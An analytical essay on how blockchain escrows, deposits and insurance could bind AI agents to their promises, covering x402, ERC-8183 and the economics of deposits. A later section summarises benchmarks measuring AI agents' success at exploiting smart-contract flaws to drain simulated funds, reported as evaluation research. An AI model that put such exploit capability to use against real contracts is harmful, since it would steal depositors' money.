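x402's *Exact Scheme*, the specification for paying a fixed price, lists what the facilitator has to check. The signature must be valid, the buyer must have enough money, and the authorisation must cover the price, fall within its time limits and never have been used before. The facilitator also simulates the transfer to make sure it would succeed. It then has the stablecoin's own contract move the money from the buyer to the seller. The facilitator never holds the money, as the crypto investment firm Galaxy points out.

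So x402 in this form only makes payments, and both sides carry some risk. The initial check moves no funds, according to Fireblocks, a digital-asset wallet provider. A server that does the work between the check and the transfer may therefore find that the buyer has spent the money elsewhere. Once the transfer has gone through, the protocol gives a buyer who received nonsense no claim on the money.

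This hardly matters for tiny purchases. If an agent pays two cents per request and the answers are bad, it stops after the first one. Schelling's alternating instalments gave the same protection, and both fail when a single delivery is large, as the $800 lunch order would be.

ERC-8004, another Ethereum standard often mentioned in connection with agent commerce, doesn't handle money and describes payments as "orthogonal to this protocol". It defines three public registries. One gives each agent an identity, a second records feedback about agents, and a third records checks of their work, for instance by someone who ran the job again. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey since updated with data to September 2026, counts 530,266 registered identities on 16 blockchains. This count is a poor guide to how many separate agents exist, let alone how many principals. Owners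 can declare which agents are theirs, but Hodge notes that nobody verifies these declarations and that most participants don't make one.

The closest thing to a common escrow for agents is a draft Ethereum standard from February 2026. In Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, a client puts the price into escrow, a provider submits a reference to its finished work, and an evaluator decides whether to pay. The evaluator can be a person, a company or a smart contract that checks a proof. The money has three ways out:

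| What happens | Who sends the transaction | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator approves the work | Evaluator | Provider, minus any fees |
| The evaluator rejects the job | Evaluator | Client |
| The job expires | Anyone | Client |

The draft holds funds until delivery, and a client cannot withdraw them before the job expires. But it has no challenge period or appeal. If the evaluator does nothing, anyone can trigger a refund to the client after expiry, even if the provider submitted the work on time. The lunch escrow treats silence in the opposite way. The evaluator can still approve the work after expiry if nobody has triggered the refund yet, so the outcome depends on which transaction is processed first.

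The lock on withdrawals protects a provider who has started work, as Crapis and colleagues argue, but only if the evaluator is independent. The draft lets the client appoint itself as evaluator, and such a client can take the work, give no verdict and collect its refund when time runs out. The provider then has to rely on the client's honesty, much as it would without an escrow.

Hooks create a less obvious version of this problem. A hook is an optional program that the escrow runs before and after most steps, for example to check the parties' identities. The client chooses the hook, and the draft mainly warns clients to pick one that works properly. However, the provider has more to lose from a faulty hook, which can block the evaluator's approval until the job expires but cannot block the client's refund. In the draft's sample code, an administrator must approve hooks before anyone can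 use them, which helps if the administrator is careful.

The sample code can pay the evaluator a fee, but only for approving work, so an evaluator that wants the fee has a reason to approve bad work. The draft requires the client to state the price it expects when it sends the money, so that nobody can change the price just beforehand, but the sample code leaves this safeguard out. An administrator can also replace the program or raise the fees while jobs are in progress. A provider's agent would need to read the deployed code as well as the standard, and to reject any job unless it trusts the evaluator, the hook and the administrator.

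*ERC-8183* has had some early use. In the developers' forum discussion of the standard, one participant called a newcomer's system the first production deployment they knew of. Evaluators on that participant's own test network judged work off-chain and then recorded the verdict on the blockchain.

Escrow may cost too much for the smallest purchases. An ordinary job under the draft takes five separate steps on the blockchain: opening the job, setting the price, funding it, submitting the work and approving it. An x402 payment takes one step. The two can be combined, since the draft lets a facilitator send transactions that the parties have signed, and the announcement of x402 version 2 mentions payments routed through custom payout logic. However, the version 2 specification lists only the "exact" scheme as currently supported.

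### How much agents are really paying

*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that by the third quarter of 2026, the blockchain analytics company Chainalysis had counted over 138 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed. The total in mid-2025 was about 1,500. More than 87% of the payments were for less than ten cents. At that size, the fee on a credit card payment can exceed the price of the purchase.

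Hodge counted 198.9 million settlements on Base and two other blockchains between May 2025 and September 2026. They totaled only about $52.7 million, an average of roughly 26 cents each.

Most of that money doesn't seem to come from AI agents. An ordinary script can also pay through x402, and it leaves the same record on the blockchain as an agent would. Hodge first removed accounts that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which cut the total to $25.62 million. He then applied two tests for agents to what remained. The looser test counted any payer whose payments went through a facilitator, averaged under a dollar and varied in size. The stricter test also required that the pattern last for months and that the payer either appear in an ERC-8004 registry or have paid more than one seller.

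By these tests, between 0.6% and 7.5% of the screened money looked agentic, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over the whole period. Hodge acknowledges that these estimates could be too low. An agent that buys the same service at the same price every day would look like a script, and many agents may work that way. But even if agents spent six times the higher estimate, they would account for less than a quarter of the original $52.7 million.

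Chainalysis also reports signs of regular use. The median time between a new wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes, and around 90% of qualifying active wallets received more money within 30 days. Grigera Naón thinks the repeat deposits suggest that developers are funding ongoing tasks. That is plausible, but a scheduled script with a regular budget would produce the same figures. Some of the early growth came from speculation. According to crypto.news, a large share of the first payments came from people buying PING, a joke cryptocurrency available only by paying through x402.

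Other counts vary widely depending on what they include. Visa puts x402's total at about $15.0 million after its own adjustments. The data company Bitquery counted every payment of the same technical form on five blockchains and got $2.6 billion for August 2026 alone, but almost nine tenths of that passed through a single contract that moves assets between blockchains. Bitquery estimated that agents on Base and Polygon moved about $57,000 that month. Hodge's estimate for agents is lower still, at $5,000 to $11,000 a month.

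These figures are evidence that software can now make very small payments cheaply and without a person approving each one. They are much weaker evidence that agents rely on machine-enforced promises, because an ordinary x402 payment goes straight to the seller, with no money held in escrow to enforce a promise.

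## How much a deposit can bind an agent

Escrow protects the payment for a deal, but an agent may also promise things that can't be put in escrow, such as keeping data private. The caterer's agent might need a list of the firm's staff, with their phone numbers and allergies, to plan the lunches. It could sell the list to an advertiser for $500, and the firm might not find out until the escrow has paid out the $800. A deposit puts the caterer's own money at risk for as long as the promise lasts.

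### The price of a believable promise

Suppose that a breach gains an agent g, and that with probability q somebody detects it and the agent forfeits its deposit, D. (How a contract learns of a breach is a separate problem.) Breaching then brings in g − qD on average, compared with nothing for keeping the promise. An agent that cares only about its average return has no reason to breach if

qD ≥ g, or equivalently D ≥ g/q.

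If g is $500 and q is 0.8, the caterer has to put down $625. A $500 deposit would match the gain, but the caterer would lose only $400 on average, so selling the list would still pay.

An honest caterer gets the deposit back, so its only cost is going without the money. At 8% a year, locking up $625 for 30 days costs 625 × 0.08 × 30/365, or about $4.11. The promise is worth making only if it adds more than that to the deal. This amount is small compared with the lunch deal's $400 of joint gain, but it would rule out an order for a single sandwich.

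The deposit can be smaller if the contract can also withhold the gain. Suppose the caterer gained its $500 by overcharging, and the contract held the money in escrow and refunded it if anyone detected the overcharge. The caterer would then keep the $500 only if the overcharge went undetected, so the necessary deposit would fall to (1 − q)g/q, or $125.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the few measurements of q. In its system, an agent's provider deposits money to back rules such as "email only the people on this list". Software logs the agent's actions, and a verifier checks the log if a user complains. Across three benchmarks, the checks caught 63.6% of the runs that contained a violation, and 79.8% after the researchers changed two of the test setups to record more information, such as the user's consent,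 in a structured form. At the higher rate, offsetting a $500 gain from a violation takes a deposit of about $627.

The share of violations caught varies widely around the average. In customer-service tests with the original records, the checks caught only 16% of one model's violations, and at that rate the deposit would have to exceed $3,000. An agent that wanted to cheat would choose the kinds of breach that the checks tend to miss.

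The checks also flagged 7.4% of the runs that contained no violation. If an honest agent loses its deposit with probability f, the condition becomes (q − f)D ≥ g, because keeping the promise now costs fD on average. With the measured rates, the minimum deposit rises to about $691. If users claimed the deposit whenever the checks supported a claim, an honest agent would lose an average of about $51 per run, more than ten times the interest on the deposit.

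### What a poor agent cannot promise

The condition also limits what a poor agent can promise. An agent that owns W can deposit at most W, so it cannot credibly promise to forgo a gain above qW. With $1,000 and a detection rate of 0.8, the limit is $800, so no deposit the agent can afford would make its promise believable if somebody offered it $2,000 for the staff list. The condition doesn't include the harm to the staff, so the limit is the same whether the leak costs them $5,000 or $5 million.

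Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed how the same limit affects people who might cause accidents. Somebody with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have. They therefore take up risky activities too readily and take too little care. They also have little reason to buy full insurance voluntarily, since 70% of the premium would cover losses they would never have had to pay.

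To adapt an example from Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), suppose an agent has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm, and a $300 check would cut that chance to 0.9%. The check prevents $1,000 of harm on average. But if the agent's owner has only $100,000 to lose, the check saves the owner just $100 on average, so the owner skips it.

The owner would behave better under a negligence rule, which makes people pay for an accident only if they failed to take proper care. Running the check would then remove the whole expected liability of $1,000, so it would be worth $300. A deposit can therefore achieve more if the agent forfeits it only when it causes harm after skipping a precaution, rather than whenever it causes harm.

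Shavell considers several remedies, each of which is harder to make work when agents are cheap to create and abandon. One is to exclude anyone who owns less than a minimum amount. Reid and colleagues suggest that agents could certify that they have sufficient funds without revealing their balance, but an agent could show the same funds to ten customers and then spend them. The money therefore has to be locked until some time after the agent stops trading. Otherwise the agent could breach, withdraw its deposit and disappear before anyone noticed. In the system that Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues built, a provider that retires a promise must wait 30 days before it can withdraw the money.

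A locked minimum deposit works fairly well against disposable agents because every new identity needs a new deposit, but it also keeps out some agents that ought to take part. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but has expected losses of only about $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude owners who could easily pay for the risk they create. In the 2005 model, the best minimum is always lower than the full harm.

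Compulsory insurance makes an agent pay for the average harm it causes, which takes much less money than a deposit covering the full harm. In Shavell's example, a person with $100,000 and a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm has an expected liability of only $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is about $5,000, which is closer to the expected harm of $10,000.

How insurance affects care depends on what the insurer can observe. An insurer that can see how careful its customers are can charge careful ones less, but otherwise customers with full cover have no financial reason to take care. Agents are hard to assess because a principal can change the model or its instructions after the insurer has inspected them. An insurer also can't charge more for a bad record if the agent returns under a new name. Cover may be hard to find too. Afroze reports in *When Algorithms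 Sail Without Owners* that large insurers such as AIG and W.R. Berkley are moving to exclude AI from standard corporate policies, while specialised cover is not yet widely available.

The remaining option is to make the principal liable. Shavell expects this to work to the extent that the principal has assets to lose and can control the agent. An established firm meets both conditions, and it gains nothing by abandoning the agent. But liability fails, as lawsuits do, when the principal is anonymous or itself judgment-proof. The companies that supply agents often have plenty of money, but they limit their liability. According to Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, the business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic issued in 2025 set the cap at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions.

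### One deposit behind many promises

An agent with many customers will want to use the same deposit for all of them. Suppose the caterer serves 20 firms, backs its promises to all of them with one $625 deposit, and could sell each firm's staff list for $500. Each firm sees a deposit large enough for its own contract. But the caterer's agent can sell all 20 lists within seconds, gaining $10,000 and risking $625.

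If an agent can breach n contracts in one move, the condition becomes

qD ≥ ng.

For 20 contracts, the deposit has to be $12,500. If each sale has a separate chance of being discovered, the caterer would be almost certain to lose its deposit, but the deposit would still have to be about $10,000 to outweigh the gain. One deposit of $625 can back all 20 promises only if the firms would discover each breach, and could withdraw, before the caterer had time for the next.

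Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues mention restaking, in which one deposit backs several services, as a way to make better use of capital. This is safe only where an agent could not break all the promises at once.

A deposit can also lose value while the contract holds it. If the caterer deposits $625 worth of a cryptocurrency and the price falls by 30%, the deposit is worth $437.50. The average penalty drops to $350, and selling the list becomes profitable again. To withstand a fall of a fraction d, the deposit must be at least g/(q(1 − d)), or about $893 in this case. Average price movements are a poor guide to choosing d, because the agent can wait for a large fall and breach then. The contract could require the agent to top up the deposit when the price falls, but an agent that has decided to breach won't add money.

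Stablecoins mostly avoid this problem as long as they hold their value. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues instead use ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, for both deposits and payouts. If ether falls against the dollar, a user who has lost dollars may receive less than the promise seemed to be worth.

### When buyer and seller both put down money

If neither side trusts the other, both can put down deposits, as in the escrow that failed Landis and Schwartzbach's test. *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, 2018) describes a contract of this kind for selling a digital file without a third party. Once both sides have locked up their money, the seller sends the file, encrypted and signed. The buyer either accepts it or submits the signed data to the contract, which checks it against the hash the seller published.

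Take the same figures as before: a file worth $1,000 to the buyer, a price of $800 and deposits of $100 each. If the seller has sent the right file, the buyer's choices lead to these gains:

| Buyer's response | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the file | $200 | $800 |
| Complains that the file is wrong | $100 | $800 |
| Submits meaningless data | $100 | −$100 |
| Does not respond | $100 | −$100 |

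A false complaint costs the buyer its deposit. Meaningless data makes the contract destroy both deposits and the payment, because it can't determine who is at fault. If the buyer never responds, all the money stays locked forever. Accepting is the buyer's best choice, and a seller who expects this does best by sending the right file. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari prove that honesty on both sides is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, however small the deposits.

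But the deposits also let the buyer extort the seller. If the buyer doesn't respond, it loses $100 and the seller loses $900. The buyer could demand $850 to accept the file, and the seller would be $50 better off paying than losing the $900. The threat isn't credible by itself, because carrying it out would cost the buyer $100. It becomes credible if the buyer has committed to it through another contract or wants a reputation for carrying out threats.

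Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover parties who will accept a loss to harm the other side, and suggest that larger deposits may help. Larger deposits make the threat more expensive for the buyer, but they also give the seller more to lose. With deposits of $1,000 each, if the buyer stays silent, the buyer loses $1,000 and the seller loses $1,800, so the buyer can demand twice as much as before.

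*Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq* (2021), a paper on producing smart contracts with machine-checked proofs, includes an escrow for physical goods in which buyer and seller each lock up twice the price. For an $800 order, each deposits $1,600. If the buyer receives the goods but never confirms delivery, the buyer loses $800 beyond the price, while the seller loses $2,400, including the goods. The proof that the contract works correctly assumes that both sides follow the protocol to the end, so it doesn't rule out extortion, such as a buyer demanding money to confirm delivery.

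A deadline after which silence counts as acceptance, as in the lunch escrow, would remove this threat.

Another difficulty is deciding who should get a forfeited deposit. Paying it to the victim compensates for the breach but also gives customers a reason to provoke one. In the system by Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, users can collect even if they tricked the agent into breaking its rule, on the grounds that the agent should have resisted. A provider can also pose as its own customer, trigger breaches and recover its deposit before real customers claim. The paper argues that everyone would see the empty reserve and the provider would lose its reputation, but this is a weak deterrent if the provider can return under another name. Destroying forfeited deposits would prevent both tricks but leave victims without compensation.

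### Protecting customers with less locked money

Several recent proposals try to get more protection from a deposit of a given size. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) does this by repairing damage before paying for it. Before an agent may change a database, for example, a contract specifies which part the agent may touch, how to restore lost data, how to calculate compensation and the maximum payment. If the agent deletes too much, the system first restores a saved copy. The deposit then pays only for the remaining losses, such as missing rows and downtime, up to the maximum.

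In a simulated database, this cut uncompensated harm roughly in half compared with repair alone, from 5,000 to 2,470 units in the main comparison. Payouts accounted for 1,198 units of the reduction, and blocking risky actions accounted for the other 1,332. An ordinary escrow company using the same rules achieved the same reduction, so the blockchain's contribution was to remove the need to trust that company.

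The simulation also tested deposits of different sizes. When failures were independent, a deposit equal to the maximum payout on one claim was enough, and larger deposits brought no further benefit. When failures were simultaneous, a deposit of ten times the maximum payout covered bursts of eight failures but not sixteen. The contract is supposed to accept a new action only if the deposit covers all open claims plus the most the new action could cost, but this check cannot limit losses from actions accepted before the first claim.

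*Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2025) proposes that agents pay a premium to an insurer, which puts down most of the deposit for them. If an agent cheats, the insurer compensates the customer and keeps the smaller deposit that the agent put down. The insurer can inspect the agent's private logs and has a reason to, because its own money is at risk.

The model assumes a judge who never makes mistakes. To compensate the customer, the insurer's deposit must be at least as large as the customer's loss. Separately, to deter the agent from cheating, the agent's own deposit plus the value of its future business must exceed what it would gain. If the gain is $500 and the agent has deposited $100, its future business must be worth more than $400.

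The insurer's money therefore protects the customer but does not directly deter the agent. An agent that its owner plans to discard tomorrow has no future business to lose, so it would have to deposit more than $500 itself, with or without insurance. The insurer's inspections might still catch such an agent before it cheats, but Hu and Chen do not measure how well this would work.

The Agentic Risk Standard, which Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, propose, covers agents that handle a customer's money, for example by trading or exchanging currency. An underwriter, which takes on the risk for a fee, estimates the probability p̂ that a job will fail. It asks the agent's provider for a deposit equal to a share σ of the amount M, and this share rises with the estimated risk. The customer pays a premium of

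p̂ × (1 − σ) × M × (1 + λ),

where λ is a surcharge for costs, profit and a safety margin. If a job involves $1,000, has an estimated failure rate of 15% and requires a 50% deposit, the provider puts down $500. With a 20% surcharge, the customer pays $90.

Hua, Peng and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. With no surcharge, customers bought cover for 44.6% of jobs, and their losses fell by 61% compared with a market without underwriting. With a surcharge of 100%, they bought cover for 12.6% of jobs, and losses fell by 24%. Failures became less common only because some providers refused to put down a deposit and some of those jobs never went ahead. The simulated agents fail at random, so the results don't show whether a deposit would make an agent behave better.

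In a single simulated run with no surcharge, the underwriter finished 1,412 units in debt even though it knew each job's true risk. This loss was bad luck, because under the formula an underwriter with perfect information breaks even on average without a surcharge. The paper concludes that a surcharge is necessary. It isn't needed to break even on average, but it helps absorb losses like this one.

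Misjudging risk was far more expensive. An underwriter that missed every risk charged nothing, covered 82% of jobs and finished 67,483 units in debt. In the simulation, customers' losses fell by as much as 91% when the underwriter underestimated risk, but that figure assumes every covered customer is fully compensated even when the underwriter has no money left.

### Who pays when the reserve runs out

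In practice, the customer usually bears the loss. In an example by Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, a reserve of one ether backs payouts to all of an agent's users, at a tenth of an ether each. If the same fault harms 1,000 users, the first ten to file claims get paid, and the other 990 wait in a queue until somebody adds money, which the contract does not require the provider to do.

An insurer can pool the risks of many agents, but this works well only if they fail independently. Suppose it covers 1,000 agents for $1,000 each, and each has a 1% chance of failing in a given month. It can expect about ten claims a month, and a reserve of $20,000 would be enough in all but about one month in 600. Now suppose all the agents use the same model, and each month there is a 1% chance that one fault makes them all fail. The average loss is still $10,000 a month, but when the fault occurs, the claims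 total $1 million and the reserve covers only 2% of them.

This worry is realistic because many agents run on models from the same few companies. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* identifies this concentration as a source of correlated losses, and Hu and Chen leave the problem to future research. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of agents, would put half of all forfeited deposits and a share of agents' earnings into a common insurance pool, so a wave of breaches would help refill it. But forfeited deposits would add little if they were small compared with the harm, or if the failures were accidents for which agents forfeit nothing.

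For catastrophic losses, GovAI suggests a mutual fund among the leading AI developers, catastrophe bonds and government backstops. These would pass the excess loss to the developers, to investors who lose their money if a catastrophe occurs, or to taxpayers.

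## How enforcement on a blockchain can fail or be overridden

An escrow or a deposit is only as reliable as the smart contract that holds the money. Thieves have emptied contracts by exploiting mistakes in the code. In a few cases, the people who run a blockchain have then taken the money back by changing records that were supposed to be permanent.

### Code that pays the wrong person

A smart contract runs its code even when the code doesn't do what its developers intended. The best-known example is The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. In spring 2016, thousands of people invested ether worth about $150 million and were to vote on which projects to fund. Members could also leave with their share, but the contract sent a departing member's ether before it reduced the member's recorded balance. On 17 June, an attacker withdrew to an account that was itself a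 program, which responded to each payment by requesting another. The contract had not yet reduced the recorded balance, so it kept paying. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, worth more than $50 million.

The fund's terms gave the code priority over any plain-language description of it. Someone claiming to be the attacker published a letter calling the ether a legitimate reward. Hardly any investors agreed, but the code did not distinguish the theft from an ordinary withdrawal.

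The lunch escrow could fail in the same way if it paid the caterer before marking the job as paid. A general-purpose escrow keeps all its customers' money in one account, so the caterer could collect its $800 repeatedly from other firms' deposits.

Mistakes also persist in well-known code. Xiao, Killian and colleagues cite Balancer, a cryptocurrency trading service that lost over $120 million in November 2025 because its code rounded some numbers in the wrong direction.

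### How well AI agents find such mistakes

In December 2025, Xiao and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a benchmark of 405 smart contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. It came from a research project linked to Anthropic. An AI agent gets a copy of a contract on a simulated blockchain and has an hour to take money from it. Ten models between them succeeded on 207 of the contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated funds.

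Models may have read about some of these thefts in training. On thefts that happened after their training data ended, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together succeeded in 19 cases (about 56%) and took up to $4.6 million. A year earlier, agents had succeeded in 2% of cases. The success rate is more informative than the amount taken, because two contracts accounted for 92% of the money.

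All of those contracts had a flaw. To see what an attacker would earn without knowing in advance which contracts were flawed, the researchers also ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's run cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, so an attacker would barely have made a profit.

We can use these figures to estimate roughly which escrows are worth attacking. About one contract in 1,400 had a flaw the agents could exploit. At that rate, scanning a contract that held only the $800 for the lunches would earn an attacker 56 cents on average, less than the scan costs. Scanning a shared escrow that held $1 million would earn about $700 on average. The developers of a popular escrow presumably check their code more carefully than most, but scanning it would still be profitable if that made flaws a hundred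 times rarer.

Another benchmark, EVMbench, contains 117 serious flaws from 40 code audits. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% at exploiting them, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, which is about six months older. EVMbench's exploit tasks run on a test blockchain without the surrounding contracts and balances of a real one. OpenZeppelin (2026), a firm that audits smart contracts, found that the benchmark marks as high severity at least four flaws that nobody could exploit in practice.

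*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) reports a very different result on 22 real thefts that took place after every tested model had been released. The best agent spotted 65% of the flaws, but none of 110 attempts produced a profitable attack. These agents had no hints and had to look up the blockchain's state and obtain the necessary tokens themselves.

In *CyberChainBench*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made the task easier by telling agents which function contained the flaw and what kind of flaw it was. GPT-5.5 scored 43.7% on 200 real thefts, where 100% means matching the original attacker's profit every time. The attempts cost $2.39 each. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 44.9% on thefts from before its training data ended and 38.8% on later ones, so memorization seems to explain only a small part of its success.

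*Beyond Copying* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) tested agents on contracts altered so that the original attack no longer worked. Two strong Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Max, correctly diagnosed about 35% of the flaws within an hour. The test did not include the leading American models.

The result that all 110 attempts failed is probably out of date. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as a step change in turning flaws into complete attacks, the stage where the earlier agents failed. This finding concerns software in general, but smart contracts are short programs with public code, and there is no obvious reason they would be harder to exploit.

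### Checking a contract before anyone uses it

Developers can run the same models on a contract before anybody puts money in it. But they need to find every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one. In tests by Peng, Wu and Zhou, the best agent found 47.5% of the known flaws in EVMbench. OpenAI notes that agents sometimes stop looking for flaws after they find one.

Repairing a flaw is harder still. In tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 produced a working repair in 23.4% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked the attack in 98.9% of cases, but it did so while keeping legitimate transactions working in only 1.1%.

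A mathematical proof can rule out whole classes of mistakes at once, but until recently writing one took months of expert work. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*, had AI agents write proofs for 35 real contracts, including core parts of the Uniswap exchange and the Safe wallet. Each proof shows that the code running on the blockchain matches a more readable specification of how it should behave. A separate program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the agent that wrote it. Proofs for nine of the larger contracts took 6 to 35 hours each, and four of the nine needed no human help after the first prompt.

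Such a proof would not have saved The DAO by itself, because a specification that put the payment before the bookkeeping, as the code did, would have matched the program perfectly. Somebody also has to state and prove the property that people care about, such as that no member can withdraw more than their share. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou do this for a simple token, proving that the balances always add up to the total supply. *VerusEval* (2026) observes that when language models write specifications, verification compares the program with its specification, but nothing compares the specification with what people intended. In the draft agent escrow *ERC-8183*, for example, a provider can lose its payment because the evaluator stays silent, and a proof could confirm that the code does exactly this.

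Models also write contracts and could introduce flaws that other models later find, although there is little evidence that this has caused losses. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions the lending service Moonwell, which lost $1.78 million through a misconfigured price feed. A related code change listed an AI tool as co-author, but Moonwell's own investigation did not attribute the loss to AI-written code.

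AI checking seems to favour the defender for a short, standard escrow, since thousands of users can share the cost of one audit and one proof. It helps less with a contract that holds deposits for years. If the developers cannot change the code, it has to withstand attacks using any model released while it holds money, but they can test it only with the models available today.

Warning the owners of a flawed contract can be difficult too. Xiao and colleagues' agents found new flaws in two contracts. The developers of the first did not reply to the researchers, who had no way to contact the developer of the second. Four days after the discovery, a real attacker took about $1,000 from the second contract.

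Hiding a contract's code would make attacks harder, but an agent needs to read an escrow's code before it can rely on it. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) tested a defence that puts extra steps between a contract's address and its real code, and AI agents frequently found the code anyway.

### Who decides which transaction comes first

A transaction usually waits in a public queue before it enters a block. Whoever produces the block can read the queue, put transactions in any order, add their own and leave others out. The profit they can make this way is called maximal extractable value, or MEV.

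Suppose a firm's agent wants to spend $10,000 on a token. A decentralised exchange holds 1,000 tokens and $100,000, and it sets its prices so that the two amounts multiplied together stay the same. Without interference, the agent would get 90.9 tokens. But a block producer who sees the order can buy just before it, which is called front-running, and sell just after it. Ignoring fees, the exchange's holdings change like this:

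| Step | Tokens in the exchange | Dollars in the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | $100,000 |
| Producer spends $10,000 and gets 90.9 tokens | 909.1 | $110,000 |
| Agent spends $10,000 and gets 75.8 tokens | 833.3 | $120,000 |
| Producer sells its 90.9 tokens for $11,803 | 924.2 | $108,197 |

The producer makes $1,803 at almost no risk, and the agent ends up with 15 fewer tokens. The agent can protect itself by setting a minimum of, say, 90 tokens, below which the purchase fails. The producer can then take at most 0.9 tokens, the difference between 90.9 and 90.

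The lunch deal has a fixed price, so nobody can gain by trading ahead of it, but it does have deadlines. If the caterer's agent falsely claims delivery, the firm's agent has 24 hours to object, and a block producer who keeps the objection out of every block during that time lets the caterer collect the $800. On Ethereum, a different producer builds a block every twelve seconds, so hardly anyone could keep a transaction out for a day. But many cheaper networks let a single company order the transactions. Some of these networks let users send a transaction through Ethereum instead, but that can take up to a day, so a 24-hour challenge period is too short there.

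*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) argues that research on cooperation between AI agents overlooks this problem, because much of it assumes a trusted mediator that collects the agents' commitments and carries them out. In real systems, the mediator has its own interests. It sees everyone's strategies before they take effect, so it can simulate the outcome and choose its own best move. One example in the paper is an auction in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are $15 and $10, the winner should pay $10, but an auctioneer who has seen both can add a fake bid of $14.99 and collect $4.99 more.

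They also expect agents to exploit the mediator. The agent that commits first can often take most of the gain, as with the ten coins, so an agent might flood the network to stop the others' commitments from reaching the mediator. It might also bribe the mediator.

The criticism still applies to experiments such as those by Tewolde and colleagues, in which the mediator was a neutral part of the test software. But Sun and colleagues support their argument with examples rather than experiments on learning agents, and all of them worked for organisations that develop or invest in blockchains. Their proposal to study AI cooperation on blockchains makes sense as a stress test, but blockchains are also where extractable value is best documented.

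Most blockchains use deposits to discourage misbehaviour by block producers, but a deposit may not deter a producer who can gain more than its value by cheating. Sun and colleagues cite an incident in April 2023 in which an Ethereum block producer broke the rules on publishing blocks and took about $20 million from trading bots. Its entire deposit was 32 ether, worth less than $60,000 at the time.

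Agents can hide a transaction's contents until its place in the order is fixed, for example by first publishing only a hash, as in the sale of a secret key. This stops a block producer from copying the transaction or trading ahead of it, but it takes two transactions, and the producer can still leave either one out.

### Who can change the rules afterwards

Many contracts have an upgrade key. Users deal with a contract called a proxy, which passes each request to a second program. Whoever holds the key can replace that program while the proxy keeps the same address and money. One developer may hold the key, or a change may need signatures from several people.

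Of the 541 attacked contracts in Huang and colleagues' data, 153 used a proxy. Nobody could repair the other 388 in place. But anyone who can repair an escrow can also rewrite it to pay themselves. Suppose a flaw has a 2% chance each year of emptying a contract, and a key holder could save half the money. The key then saves depositors an average of 1% of their money a year. It is worth having only if the yearly chance that the holder steals the money, or loses the key to a thief, is below 1%.

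A common safeguard is to announce each change several days before it takes effect, so that users can read the new code and withdraw if they object. This doesn't help a caterer whose deposit is locked, because the lock exists to prevent withdrawal. An escrow for agents would do better to apply new code only to new jobs and let existing ones finish under the old code, although the developers then could not fix a flaw in the code governing existing jobs.

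Even a contract without a key depends on the blockchain beneath it, which people can also change. After the theft from The DAO, a waiting period in the contract kept the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks. Ethereum's developers used the time to write new software that moved The DAO's ether to a contract from which members could claim refunds. On 20 July 2016 most of the network switched to it, causing a split known as a hard fork. A minority refused on the grounds that the record should never change, and their version, Ethereum Classic, still exists.

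Recent overrides have needed fewer people and less time. In April 2026, a thief took $292 million from Kelp DAO, a cryptocurrency service, and left part of it on Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum. Arbitrum has a Security Council of twelve people who can change its core contracts in an emergency. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* reports that the council froze stolen funds about two days after the theft, with information from law enforcement about the thief's identity. Nine members approved the freeze, according to Traders Union's *Arbitrum locks more than 30,000 ETH stolen from Kelp DAO* (2026).

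Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how the council moved 30,766 ether out of the thief's account without the private key that is normally required. In a single step, the council replaced one of the network's contracts with a version that had an extra function, used that function to move the ether, and restored the old contract. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) estimates that the ether was worth about $71.1 million. It can now be moved only by a further decision of Arbitrum's governance.

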